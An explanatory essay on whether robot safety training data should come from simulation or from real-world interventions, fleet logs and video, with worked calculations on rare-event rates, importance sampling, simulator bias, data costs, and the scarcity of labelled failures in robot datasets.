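# Simulation or Real-World Interventions as the Source of Robot Safety Training Data

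## What a safety training signal is and where robots can get one

A safety training signal is any data from which a robot can learn that an action or situation is dangerous. Examples include a penalty for hitting a wall in a simulator, a correction by a supervisor who seizes the controls, and a recording that somebody has marked as a failure. Robots need such data when they run on a learned policy, a program that converts sensor readings into actions and is trained on examples instead of built from rules an engineer wrote. Engineers can still put a speed limit or an emergency stop around a learned policy, but most of what the robot does near a hazard will depend on what its training data contained about that hazard. The data can come from simulators, people who take over a failing robot, logs of robots in service, or video of human accidents, and roboticists disagree about which to rely on.

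A home robot may have to carry a hot drink across a living room where a child may run past. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) treats some failures of household robots, such as a software crash or a worn motor, as inevitable, and rates the danger by how probable a harmful contact is and how severe it would be. Both can change from minute to minute as the robot carries the drink. Fresh tea above a toddler is more dangerous than lukewarm tea above kitchen tiles. Similarly, *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) describes spills as a serious threat in an older adult's home but possibly a lesser one in a factory. A single fixed rule about carrying mugs is therefore inadequate, which is much of the reason for trying to teach the robot caution by example.

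### How a policy learns

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. A teleoperator, a person who controls or supervises a robot from a distance, steers it through the task while a computer stores the camera images and the commands. One such recording is a demonstration. In the plainest variety, behaviour cloning, the training program adjusts the policy so as to lower the quantity

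$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h,g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is what the robot has sensed so far, $g$ is the task, $a$ is the action the teleoperator took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h,g)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that action. The better the policy predicts the teleoperator's actions, the lower the average, but the average covers only the moments in $\mathcal{D}$. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), explains that when the robot is in use, each action changes what it senses next, so a small error such as a misaligned grip can lead to views that no demonstration contains. A low training error doesn't guarantee that the policy will act well in those situations.

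Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to raise a numerical score. A reward $r_t$ follows each step, and training tries to maximise the expected total

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the attempt and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody has to show the robot the right action. Somebody does have to supply the score, either as a formula over measured quantities or as a reward model, which is a model trained to score robot behaviour in place of a human judge. Whatever the score leaves out stays unprotected. Gao and colleagues give the example that a computer can work out distance from the positions of objects, whereas cleanliness takes other evidence. The temperature of the tea is like cleanliness in this respect, unless the robot carries a heat sensor.

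Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it generates the control commands itself, which excludes systems that choose from a set of ready-made skills. Developers commonly start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Such a network can probably recognize a child or a steaming mug in a picture, but web data do not supply the force a particular gripper needs to hold that mug, or the distance a particular robot needs to stop without spilling the drink.

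VLAs learn mostly by imitation. Researchers have begun to add reinforcement learning, but Kawaharazuka and colleagues found in 2025 that most of these efforts stayed in simulation or simplified physical set-ups, partly because letting a real robot explore is unsafe.

### Finishing the task and finishing it safely

Suppose the robot makes three trips with the tea. On the first, the child is in another room and the robot delivers the tea. On the second, the child runs under the robot's arm and the mug passes a few inches above her head, but the robot still delivers the tea. On the third, the child comes in and the robot stops, puts the mug on a shelf and doesn't deliver the tea. If we score the trips only by whether the tea arrives, the first two get full marks and the third gets zero.

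The second trip is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot manipulation, draws the same distinction when discussing safety evaluation: a robot can complete a task with unstable grasps, excessive force and near misses, and it can fail safely if it detects the risk early and avoids harm. Task success is therefore a poor measure of safety, but *TAIL-Safe* (2026) observes that research on imitation learning has traditionally judged policies by it and has only begun to discuss how they fail.

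The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to measure task progress with a reward and harm or rule-breaking with a separate cost. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under a set limit.

An example with invented figures shows why one might prefer limiting average harm to subtracting it from the reward. Suppose a quick trip earns 1 point and a slow one 0.8, a scald loses 100 points, and the chance of a scald is one in 1,000 on the quick trip and one in 10,000 on the slow one. The quick trip is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points on average and the slow trip 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.79, so a policy trained on the single score will rush. A limit of one scald in 5,000 trips rules out rushing, regardless of the points. But the limit applies only to the average, and Kim and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may still permit individual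 violations. These methods also work only if the data marks which moments count as harm.

### Why good examples leave the danger unmarked

Suppose the mug never comes within 80 centimetres of the child in 500 careful demonstrations of the tea delivery. The recordings are equally consistent with danger beginning at 79 centimetres or at 5. A learner could guess that the teleoperators kept their distance because closeness is dangerous, but they may have had another reason, such as a sofa in the way.

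To show a robot which states are unsafe, the training data must either include recordings of unsafe states or specify the boundary between safe and unsafe ones. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) takes the second approach. The designer writes a function $l(x)$ of the robot's state $x$, and every state with $l(x) \le 0$ belongs to the "failure set" that the robot must avoid. In navigation, $l(x)$ can be the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. This works for a wall, but for hot tea near a running child, the designer would have to include temperature, fill level and the child's speed in the formula and choose the numbers.

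Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, measured what recordings from the wrong side add. They drove a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner through a cluttered room and gathered 200,000 samples, nine from successful runs for every one from a run that ended in a collision. Then they trained policies in four ways and tested them in three simulated rooms:

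| Training method | Test runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successful runs only | 13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from the stored successful runs only | 12.3% |
| The same, with collisions mixed straight into the data | 14.8% |
| The same, with collisions used only to estimate value | 10.9% |

"Value" here is the system's running estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. In the last method, collisions lowered that estimate in hazardous places, while the policy copied only successful actions. Simple mixing performed worst, plausibly because, as the paper explains, a recorded crash contains information about where not to be but no good action to copy. The gain is modest. The gap between 13.1% and 10.9% is smaller than the spread between repeated trials of behaviour cloning, and part of it came from the change of algorithm rather than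 the collision data. The result is therefore better evidence about how to use failures than about how much they help. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that failed and nearly failed runs are often discarded or given only a coarse label, so most robot datasets contain little failure data to use.

### Four places to get the signal

In simulation, a computer program calculates how the robot and its surroundings move. It can record everything that happens, including positions, speeds, contact forces and the exact moment at which the mug tips. The program labels every frame using a rule the designer wrote, and nobody gets hurt while the data accumulate. But errors in the program make the data less reliable. Gao and colleagues describe a household simulator in which dirt particles vanish when a cleaning tool touches them, so success at scrubbing there is little evidence of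 how much force real scrubbing takes. They also report a test with a cabinet. Training in an exact digital copy of the scene gave 100% success in the copy but 25% on the real cabinet, while training across merely similar scenes gave 90% on the real one. Such a loss of performance or safety on a physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap. Some newer simulators, called world models, are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what the robot would see after an action. Errors or omissions in the recordings carry over into their predictions.

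In a takeover, a human supervisor takes control from the policy and corrects its behavior. This is also called an intervention or, in driving, a disengagement. A good record contains the situation beforehand, the action the policy proposed, the action the person took instead, and the outcome. The supervisor labels the data by acting, which takes little extra work but leaves the label ambiguous. She might snatch the mug back from the child's path, which is a protective withdrawal, or finish the delivery because the robot has stalled beside a chair, which is help with the task. Gao and colleagues stress that the two teach different things and must be recorded separately. In the seconds before the takeover, anyone near the robot is at risk, and here the child's safety depends on the supervisor's attention and reflexes.

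Fleet logs are the sensor, action and event records kept by robots or vehicles in service. They cover ordinary use around real people and objects, including near misses that nobody noticed at the time. Because they come from ordinary use, most are unlabelled. An automatic trigger, such as a sudden stop or a spike in contact force, can flag a stretch of the log for a reviewer, who then decides what happened. Someone also has to separate real failures from faulty records. A dropped cup and a frozen camera may both show up as unsuccessful runs, but only the dropped cup gives information about the robot's behaviour. Customers, their families and passers-by bear the risk, because the robot is already working around them.

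Video of human accidents can be collected without a robot. A clip of a parent who stumbles with a mug as a child runs in shows the approach, the spill and the aftermath. Because the accident has already happened, collecting the clip adds no physical danger, although it raises questions of consent. Annotators can label the clip afterwards, or the uploader's caption can serve as the label. The video contains no robot commands or force measurements, so a training program has to infer the actions and translate them to a robot's body. The large video collections that roboticists use today, such as Ego4D, consist mainly of everyday activity rather than accidents. Robots also have failures that human accidents don't show, such as an arm blocking the robot's own camera.

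### The dispute, and five criteria for judging it

Simulation is cheap and harmless. A designer who has thought of the running child can simulate her running past a million times, varying her direction and how full the mug is. But a simulator contains only the hazards its builders modelled. If none of them thought of a child reaching up and pulling the string of the tea bag, that hazard is missing from all million runs. Real-world data can include hazards the builders forgot, and they show how real liquids and real children behave. But dangerous moments are rare, robots and supervisors cost money, and collecting the data can itself do harm. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that teaching robots to behave safely in dangerous situations may mean putting people and robots in harm's way to get the recordings, a trade-off it calls largely underexplored. It suggests web text,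 images and human video as one possible way to reduce the harm. Some real-world data can be gathered quickly. In the QT-Opt project, seven robot arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours, because a camera could check each result and dropping the object back into the bin reset the scene, which isn't possible after a scald.

The sources can be compared on several criteria. Coverage is the share of the hazards met in use that appear in the training data, and the tea-bag string is a failure of coverage. Realism is how closely the recorded events match what the robot will meet, so a simulated child who runs only in straight lines at constant speed is covered but unrealistic. Label quality is how reliably the data mark what was dangerous, when the danger began and why. Cost here means money and working hours, including those of teleoperators and reviewers, not the penalty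 used in reinforcement learning.

Imposed risk is the danger that people bear while data are gathered, whether or not they agreed to it. Current software can only partly reduce this risk. In AutoRT, a system that lets robots choose their own practice tasks, a language model proposes tasks, and written safety rules screen them. In the test that Gao and colleagues cite, the screen rejected 17 of 31 unsafe proposals, and human overseers had to guard against the other 14.

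## The hours and cost of meeting a rare hazard, in the world and in a simulator

A fleet of tea-carrying robots will make thousands of uneventful deliveries for each one in which a child runs under the mug. The time the fleet needs to record enough of those moments for training depends mainly on how often they happen.

Suppose dangerous moments arrive at an average rate of $r$ per hour, and one moment makes the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of recording at least one in $t$ hours is

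$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving gives $t = -\ln(0.05)/r$, or about $3/r$ hours.

If robots meet one dangerous moment per 10,000 hours of work, a rate chosen only for illustration, a developer needs about 30,000 hours to be 95% sure of recording one. Recording a thousand takes about 10 million hours, or 1,250 days for 1,000 robots working eight hours a day. A simulator that stages such a moment, for example a running child, in every one-minute episode produces 1,000 examples in under 17 simulated hours.

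For comparison, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* pools 10,208 hours of recordings from six families of robot datasets, some of them simulated. If all of these hours came from robots in ordinary service, we'd expect about one dangerous moment at the assumed rate, and a 36% chance of none.

The formula applies the same rate of danger to every hour, but the rate varies between homes. If one home in ten has a toddler, and toddlers are involved in all the dangerous moments, the rate is one per 1,000 hours in those homes and zero elsewhere. A developer who sent robots only to homes with toddlers would need 1 million hours instead of 10 million, but the robots would spend all of those hours near small children.

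### How many miles it takes to demonstrate safety

The same formula works in reverse. If a robot runs for $n$ hours without an accident, we can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. If $R$ is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and $C$ is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is

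$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a failure rate, and to show an improvement over human drivers:

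| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

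Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars went on sale. Their conclusion was about proving safety, and a developer might need far fewer events to train a cautious policy than to prove it cautious. But training and proof both require dangerous events, which test-driving produces at the same slow rate for either purpose.

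### Oversampling danger in a simulator

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a paper on rare-event simulation, points out that safety-critical events are seldom observed in simulation either, because a faithful simulator makes them as rare as they are on the road. The 17-hour figure above depends on staging the danger, but a simulator in which a child runs past every minute gives no information about how often children do so on real roads.

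Importance sampling recovers that information. The tester makes dangerous episodes more common than they really are, then reduces the weight of each one to compensate. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of an episode $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the staged version. The estimated crash rate over $n$ staged episodes is

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

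where $\mathbb{I}(x_i)$ is 1 if the episode ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If staging makes an episode 1,000 times as common, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In 2023 Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a neural network to choose when to make one of the simulated cars around the vehicle under test do something dangerous. The rest of the time, those cars behaved like recorded human drivers. Training such a network is also difficult because crashes are rare. Most of the available data contain little information about a rare event, so the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as the event gets rarer (*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, 2022). Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the moments in which no crash was near. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the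 network learned to cause crashes, which the same algorithm failed to do when trained on all the data.

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in about one in 6 million ordinary tests and one in 310 staged ones. After reweighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate, within the experiment's precision. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 staged tests on average, compared with 190 million ordinary ones. The team then drove a real car among virtual cars on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other.

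Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because they have the same expected value as estimates from simulated ordinary traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, the estimates will be wrong, even though the staged tests produce them 2,000 times faster. The team modelled moving vehicles and road layout but not other influences such as weather.

Later research dealt with some of these limits. A network that learns which situations are dangerous for one vehicle model may choose badly for another, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) concentrates on situations where the model and the vehicle under test differ in safety. A University of Michigan team turned from testing to training. University of Michigan Engineering's news release *Self-driving cars* reports that training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance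 by 90% at the university's test track. In simulated tests, it says, near misses occurred a thousand times as often as crashes. This ratio should not be assumed to hold for hot drinks, but if it did, a fleet that recorded 1,000 near misses would also scald about one person.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated human drivers with real drivers in Michigan. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real drivers' rate of 3.00 over five years, and the mix of crash types was similar. When the team put Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, into simulated traffic with added danger, they estimated that it crashed about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. They also found faults that nobody had been looking for, such as unexpected stops at certain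 roundabouts, and the developers then fixed them.

These results are good evidence that staging dangerous events can greatly reduce the testing needed when the real events are well documented. The Michigan team had large collections of recorded driving and years of crash statistics to check against. A developer of home robots would need similar data on how often children run under a robot's arm and what happens when they do.

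### Low variance and unknown bias

Even when the rates are right, the simulated events may be slightly wrong. Suppose we want to know how far from a running child the robot must begin to brake. Each event, real or simulated, gives one distance, and the distances vary because children run at different speeds. Let $\theta$ be the true average distance, $\theta_{\text{sim}}$ the average that the simulator would give after unlimited runs, and $\hat{\theta}$ the average over $n$ actual runs. The error splits into two parts:

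$$\hat{\theta} - \theta = (\hat{\theta} - \theta_{\text{sim}}) + (\theta_{\text{sim}} - \theta)$$

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as runs accumulate. The second is the mismatch between simulator and world, which I'll write as $b$, and no number of runs changes it. If single events vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{\theta}-\theta)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + b^2$$

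Statisticians call the first term variance and the second squared bias. With $m$ real events and no systematic error in recording them, the average squared error is $\sigma^2/m$. Real data therefore give a smaller average squared error than an unlimited number of simulated runs once $m$ exceeds $\sigma^2/b^2$.

The table uses an invented $\sigma$ of 20 centimetres. The last column gives the time the 1,000-robot fleet would need to collect the real examples, at one per 10,000 hours.

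| Mismatch | Typical error, 1,000 simulated examples | Typical error, 1 million simulated examples | Real examples that do as well as 1,000 simulated ones | Fleet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10.0 cm | 10.0 cm | 4 | 5 days |
| 2 cm | 2.1 cm | 2.0 cm | 91 | 114 days |
| 1 cm | 1.2 cm | 1.0 cm | 286 | 358 days |
| None | 0.6 cm | 0.02 cm | 1,000 | 1,250 days |

Suppose the simulated tea is too thick and sloshes less than real tea, so the simulator gives a braking distance 10 centimetres too short. Five real near misses would then give a better estimate of the braking distance than any number of simulated ones. The developer could not detect the error from the simulated data, because averages from repeated batches of a million runs would typically agree to within a fraction of a millimetre and all be 10 centimetres too short. If the error were 1 centimetre, the simulator would be the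 better source for most of the first year.

An average braking distance is also too short for the faster children. A safe robot needs a distance long enough for nearly all children, and estimating that takes more examples, real or simulated, than estimating the average.

Real recordings can also be biased. If the robot saves a clip only when it brakes suddenly, the log will omit near misses in which the robot should have braked but didn't. A fleet tested mostly in the homes of careful volunteers will record children who are better behaved than most. More data doesn't reduce these biases either, though auditing hours the robot didn't flag can reveal the missing near misses.

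A policy depends on many quantities like this one, and the mismatch may differ for each. Distance to a wall is easy to simulate accurately, while the motion of liquid in a tilting mug is harder. A developer could reasonably trust simulation for the wall and use scarce real examples for the liquid.

### Hazards nobody thought of

For a hazard that the simulator's builders left out, such as the tea-bag string, coverage is zero. Importance sampling can't raise it, because it can't give a larger weight to an event that the simulator never produces. Feng and colleagues state that $q(x)$ must be above zero for every episode that can both occur and end in a crash.

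A working fleet doesn't have this blind spot, but it has to run until the hazard occurs. Suppose children pull the string once per 100,000 robot-hours. The 1,000-robot fleet has a 95% chance of recording it at least once within 300,000 robot-hours, or about 38 days. Somebody still has to find the event in the log, and a child may already have been burned.

Some hazards are also hard to stage because they start long before anyone is in danger. Kim and colleagues describe planning errors that have no effect until the robot handles a particular object later in the task. A one-minute episode that begins when the child enters the living room leaves out the robot's decision to fill the mug to the brim in the kitchen ten minutes earlier. The simulator could run the whole task, but then 1,000 examples would take far more than 17 hours.

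In a generative simulator, a trained model composes the scenes or controls the people and vehicles in them, so the builders don't have to script each danger. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, three cars boxed in the vehicle under test and caused a crash, a manoeuvre that nobody had scripted. But each simulated car was limited to 31 accelerations and two lane changes, so the simulator could combine these actions in new ways but couldn't produce a child chasing a ball into the road.

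Language models can suggest a wider range of hazards to simulate. *SPHINX* (2026) describes driving systems that use them to write dangerous scenes. A language model asked how a child might be scalded could well suggest the tea-bag string, since parents write about such accidents online. Someone would still have to build a string that the child in the simulator can pull.

Generators trained on ordinary recordings have a different problem, which is that the recordings contain little danger. *RCG* (2025) reports that driving logs contain almost no safety-critical events, so it uses examples of real crashes to judge whether generated ones are plausible. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from the moment of collision and works backwards to a plausible approach. Usually, a designer writes a score that simulated cars maximise by endangering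 the vehicle, and the paper argues that this method is costly and limits the variety of collisions.

More variety doesn't always make a policy safer. *SPHINX* cautions that diverse scenes may not help improve the particular policy under test. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained two driving models, UniAD and SparseDrive, on photorealistic generated hazards and tested them in a different simulated environment. UniAD's collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, and its frontal and side collisions became slightly more common, while SparseDrive improved much more. Generative simulators have widened coverage in driving, but the benefits have been uneven, and driving involves little of the grasping and pouring that a home robot does.

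### What the examples cost

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* attributes the cost of real-robot data to the hardware, operator and scene resetting that each hour requires. In simulation, each extra run costs almost nothing once the objects, tasks and software exist. Prices vary widely between projects, so the prices below are invented, and only their proportions matter. They are for 1,000 examples of one hazard that occurs once per 10,000 hours.

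| Source | Assumed expense | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Robots run only to collect data | 10 million hours at $40: $30 for a teleoperator and $10 for the robot | $400 million |
| Robots already in paid service | Review of one flagged clip per ten hours, two minutes each at $30 an hour | $1 million |
| Staged simulation | $200,000 to build and check the scene, plus 17 hours of computing at $1 | $200,000 |

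Teleoperator wages make up most of the first total. If one teleoperator could supervise ten robots, that total would fall to $130 million, which is still far too much for 1,000 examples. Running robots solely to wait for rare accidents is a poor plan at almost any plausible wage. Logs from paid service are much cheaper because customers have already paid for the hours, and the developer pays only to find the dangerous moments. The estimate for logs also assumes that the automatic trigger catches every dangerous moment.

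In this example, nearly all the cost of simulation comes from building the scene, and very little comes from computing. Someone has to enter the weight of the mug, the friction of its handle, how the tea flows and how fast it cools, then check the result against real objects, which takes real data. Liu and colleagues used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to set their simulator's probabilities for a single driving manoeuvre, in which another car cuts in front.

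The comparison changes with the number of hazards. Suppose there are 50, each occurring once per 10,000 hours. The same 10 million hours of service logs would contain about 1,000 examples of each, and reviewing the logs would still cost $1 million. Building 50 separate simulations would cost $10 million, although many could reuse the same models of a kitchen and a mug. Simulation is cheapest for a few known hazards that need many examples. Service logs become more attractive as the number of hazards grows, if a large fleet is already operating and its owners accept the risk to people nearby.

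### The hazard rate and the mismatch

Most of these calculations use an assumed rate of one dangerous moment per 10,000 hours. If the rate were one per 1,000 hours, the fleet would collect its 1,000 examples in 125 days and might hardly need a simulator for that hazard. At one per million hours, collecting them would take 342 years.

To find the true accident rate, developers must count operating hours as well as accidents. The figures are incomplete even for self-driving cars, which operate on public roads under official supervision. Companies in the United States must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Rates can also change with each new version of a policy, so last year's count may not apply to this year's robots.

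The size of the mismatch is harder to measure because that takes real examples. With four near misses and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the real average is uncertain by about 10 centimetres, so developers could detect a large mismatch but not a small one. They can measure part of the mismatch without waiting for accidents, by running a physical robot carrying cold water past a dummy on a rail. This would expose errors in the simulated braking and sloshing, but it would not show how a real child moves when she notices the robot.

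## How few failures and unsafe actions robot datasets contain

Laboratories and companies have published millions of recordings of robots at work, but most show success. Datasets that include failures rarely label whether anyone or anything was in danger. A developer who can't wait 10 million hours for dangerous moments would therefore find few labeled examples in these recordings.

### What the large datasets contain

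*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pools 60 existing datasets covering 22 kinds of robot. For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people steered identical robot arms through tasks in 52 buildings and marked each attempt as successful or not. To gather more runs with less human effort, *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) supplements its demonstrations with runs by a simple program working unattended. It reports that the program often fails. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (AgiBot-World-Contributors, 2025) covers 217 tasks, with people checking the recordings as they come in.

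| Dataset | Recorded runs | Failures marked | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Over 1 million | No total reported | Task, for part of the data |
| DROID | About 92,000 | About 16,000 (17%) | Task, building, type of room |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,096 | No total reported | Task, where moved objects ended up |
| AgiBot World | Over 1 million | Recoveries from failure within a run | Steps and skills |

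DROID's official size of 76,000 runs excludes the 16,000 failures that Khazatsky and colleagues also release. We can only set a rough ceiling on the share of failures in BridgeData V2. It would be 16% if all 9,731 runs of the unattended program failed and all 50,365 demonstrations succeeded. O'Neill and colleagues describe their collection by robot, scene, skill and object, but not by outcome.

None of the labels in the table concerns harm. DROID uses the same failure mark for a gripper that closed on air and one that knocked a glass off the table. Dangerous moments are probably very rare in these datasets anyway. DROID's successful runs total 350 hours, and at the rate assumed earlier of one dangerous moment per 10,000 hours, there is about a 3% chance that they include any. Most of BridgeData V2 comes from seven toy kitchens, which have no hot liquids to spill.

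Quality checks remove faulty recordings but don't supply the missing failures. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes automatic checks on the 10,208 hours of recordings its team pooled. The checks detect jumps in motion, extreme values, and mismatches between a robot's commands and its movements, and they mark 135 hours for exclusion. They could also remove a few real accidents, since a hard collision may produce a jump in motion.

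Some companies have started to keep more recordings of robot errors. AGIBOT, the company behind AgiBot World, included runs by learned policies and human corrections in one part of its 2026 release. These recordings include failures, departures from the intended behaviour and recoveries from errors. A failure in this data may still be harmless, such as a dropped sponge.

### Failed runs and unsafe runs

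A run fails if the robot doesn't complete its task. It is unsafe if the robot harms or endangers people, objects, itself or its surroundings, which is close to how Kim and colleagues define physical safety. Here are invented figures for 1,000 tea deliveries:

| | Tea delivered | Tea not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in danger | 850 | 115 |
| Somebody in danger | 30 | 5 |

Under a success-or-failure label, 120 of these runs count as failures, and only 5 of those were unsafe. The other 30 unsafe runs count as successes. The 115 harmless failures would include missed grasps, but also trips on which the robot noticed the child and put the mug on a shelf. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of failures and no unsafe actions, or only successes and many near misses.

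Some smaller datasets come closer to marking harm. *RoboVAD* (2026), a benchmark for spotting anomalies in videos of robot arms, lists several. ARMBench covers damage that warehouse robots cause to goods, and another dataset records failed handovers between robots and people, with force measurements. *COFFAIL* (2026) contains successful and abnormal runs by a physical robot preparing coffee, which is about as close to the tea delivery as published data get. According to *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), RoboFAC has 9,440 failed runs of 16 tasks, some of them simulated. That is large for a failure dataset, but less than 1% of the size of Open X-Embodiment.

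*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) labels anomalies and failures separately in its dataset of ten household and industrial tasks. An unfamiliar object on the table is an anomaly, but it becomes part of a failure only if the robot mishandles something. Safety labels must make the same distinction, because a system that treats everything unusual as dangerous would stop a robot from delivering tea when there was a new lamp in the room.

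Even the success labels may be wrong. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 runs flagged as successful in each of two simulated tasks. The robot had failed in 48% of the runs on one task and 32% on the other. The simulator varied the friction and the positions of objects, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often DROID's human collectors made mistakes. The paper also observes that the large datasets provide no measure of how accurate their labels are.

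### Why the failures are missing

Teleoperators try to do the task well. One who drops a full mug has to clean up, reset the scene and perhaps repair the robot, and most training programs can't use the recording. The program used in BridgeData V2 could fail thousands of times because the robot arm was cheap and the objects were hard to damage. Few developers would let a similar program repeatedly attempt tasks with boiling water.

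Developers then remove many of the failures that do occur. Behaviour cloning copies whatever actions it is given, so failed runs are bad training data for it. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the shortage to this removal and to the time and hardware risk that physical failures involve.

Companies operate robots for the most hours, so they probably have the most failures, but they publish few of them. Tian and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, where most safety-critical failure data is proprietary. One exception is a set of dashcam crash videos from the company Nexar. Companies may worry that published failures would help competitors or be used against them in court.

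Tian and colleagues ask companies and laboratories to stop discarding data from the failures that already happen in testing and service, and to agree on common formats and categories for sharing it. This avoids the ethical problems of provoking accidents to collect data. They also want more artificial failures, such as the simulated collisions and falls in *DenseReward* (2026), to supplement real ones.

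### What the shortage does to reward models

Developers use a reward model to score a policy's attempts during reinforcement learning, and sometimes to choose between actions while the robot is working. If the reward model gives high scores to spills, training can make the robot spill more.

Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites try out policies on physical robots. An evaluator gives the robot an instruction, runs several policies from similar starting positions without knowing which is which, and scores each run from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward models ranked the runs in the same order as the evaluators, using 723 tasks with two to six runs each.

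For a task $c$, let $P_c$ be the set of pairs of runs to which the evaluator gave different scores, and $D_c$ the share of those pairs that the reward model puts in the opposite order. The ordering accuracy over all tasks is

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_c |P_c|\, D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

This is simply the fraction of pairs that the model and the evaluator rank the same way. Random guessing gives 0.5.

The three models had different substitutes for real failures. ReWind was trained on successful runs from Open X-Embodiment, plus fake failures made by shuffling or altering those runs. GVL had no robot training. It uses a general model trained on web images and text, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5, to score each video frame. Dopamine started from a similar general model, which its developers trained further on estimates of task progress.

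| Type of task | Number of tasks | Ordering accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 427 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Turning an object to a new position | 68 | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Pouring | 30 | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using a tool | 47 | 0.52 to 0.62 |

The models were less accurate when success depended more on how the robot did the task. In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising.

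Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically over-reward bad behaviour. The ordering results alone can't establish this, because a model that added 20 points to every run would still put the runs in the same order and have the same accuracy. The evidence for over-rewarding comes from the videos, and the paper shows only a few of them. The evaluators' scores also combine task completion, quality and safety, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the models recognize danger in particular.

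### What examples of failure added

Next, the team gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. They tried three versions:

- Written descriptions, which a language model summarized from the evaluators' comments, made almost no difference.
- Descriptions with images from real failed runs raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but didn't help with tool use.
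- Adding a score for each moment of the failed run raised accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

RoboArena has only one score per run, so the team had to construct the moment-by-moment scores. They had GVL score a pair of runs ten times, kept a result that ranked the two runs as the evaluator had, and used the worse run's scores as the example. In a run where the robot dropped a wiper, GVL lowered its score at the moment of the drop only when given such an example.

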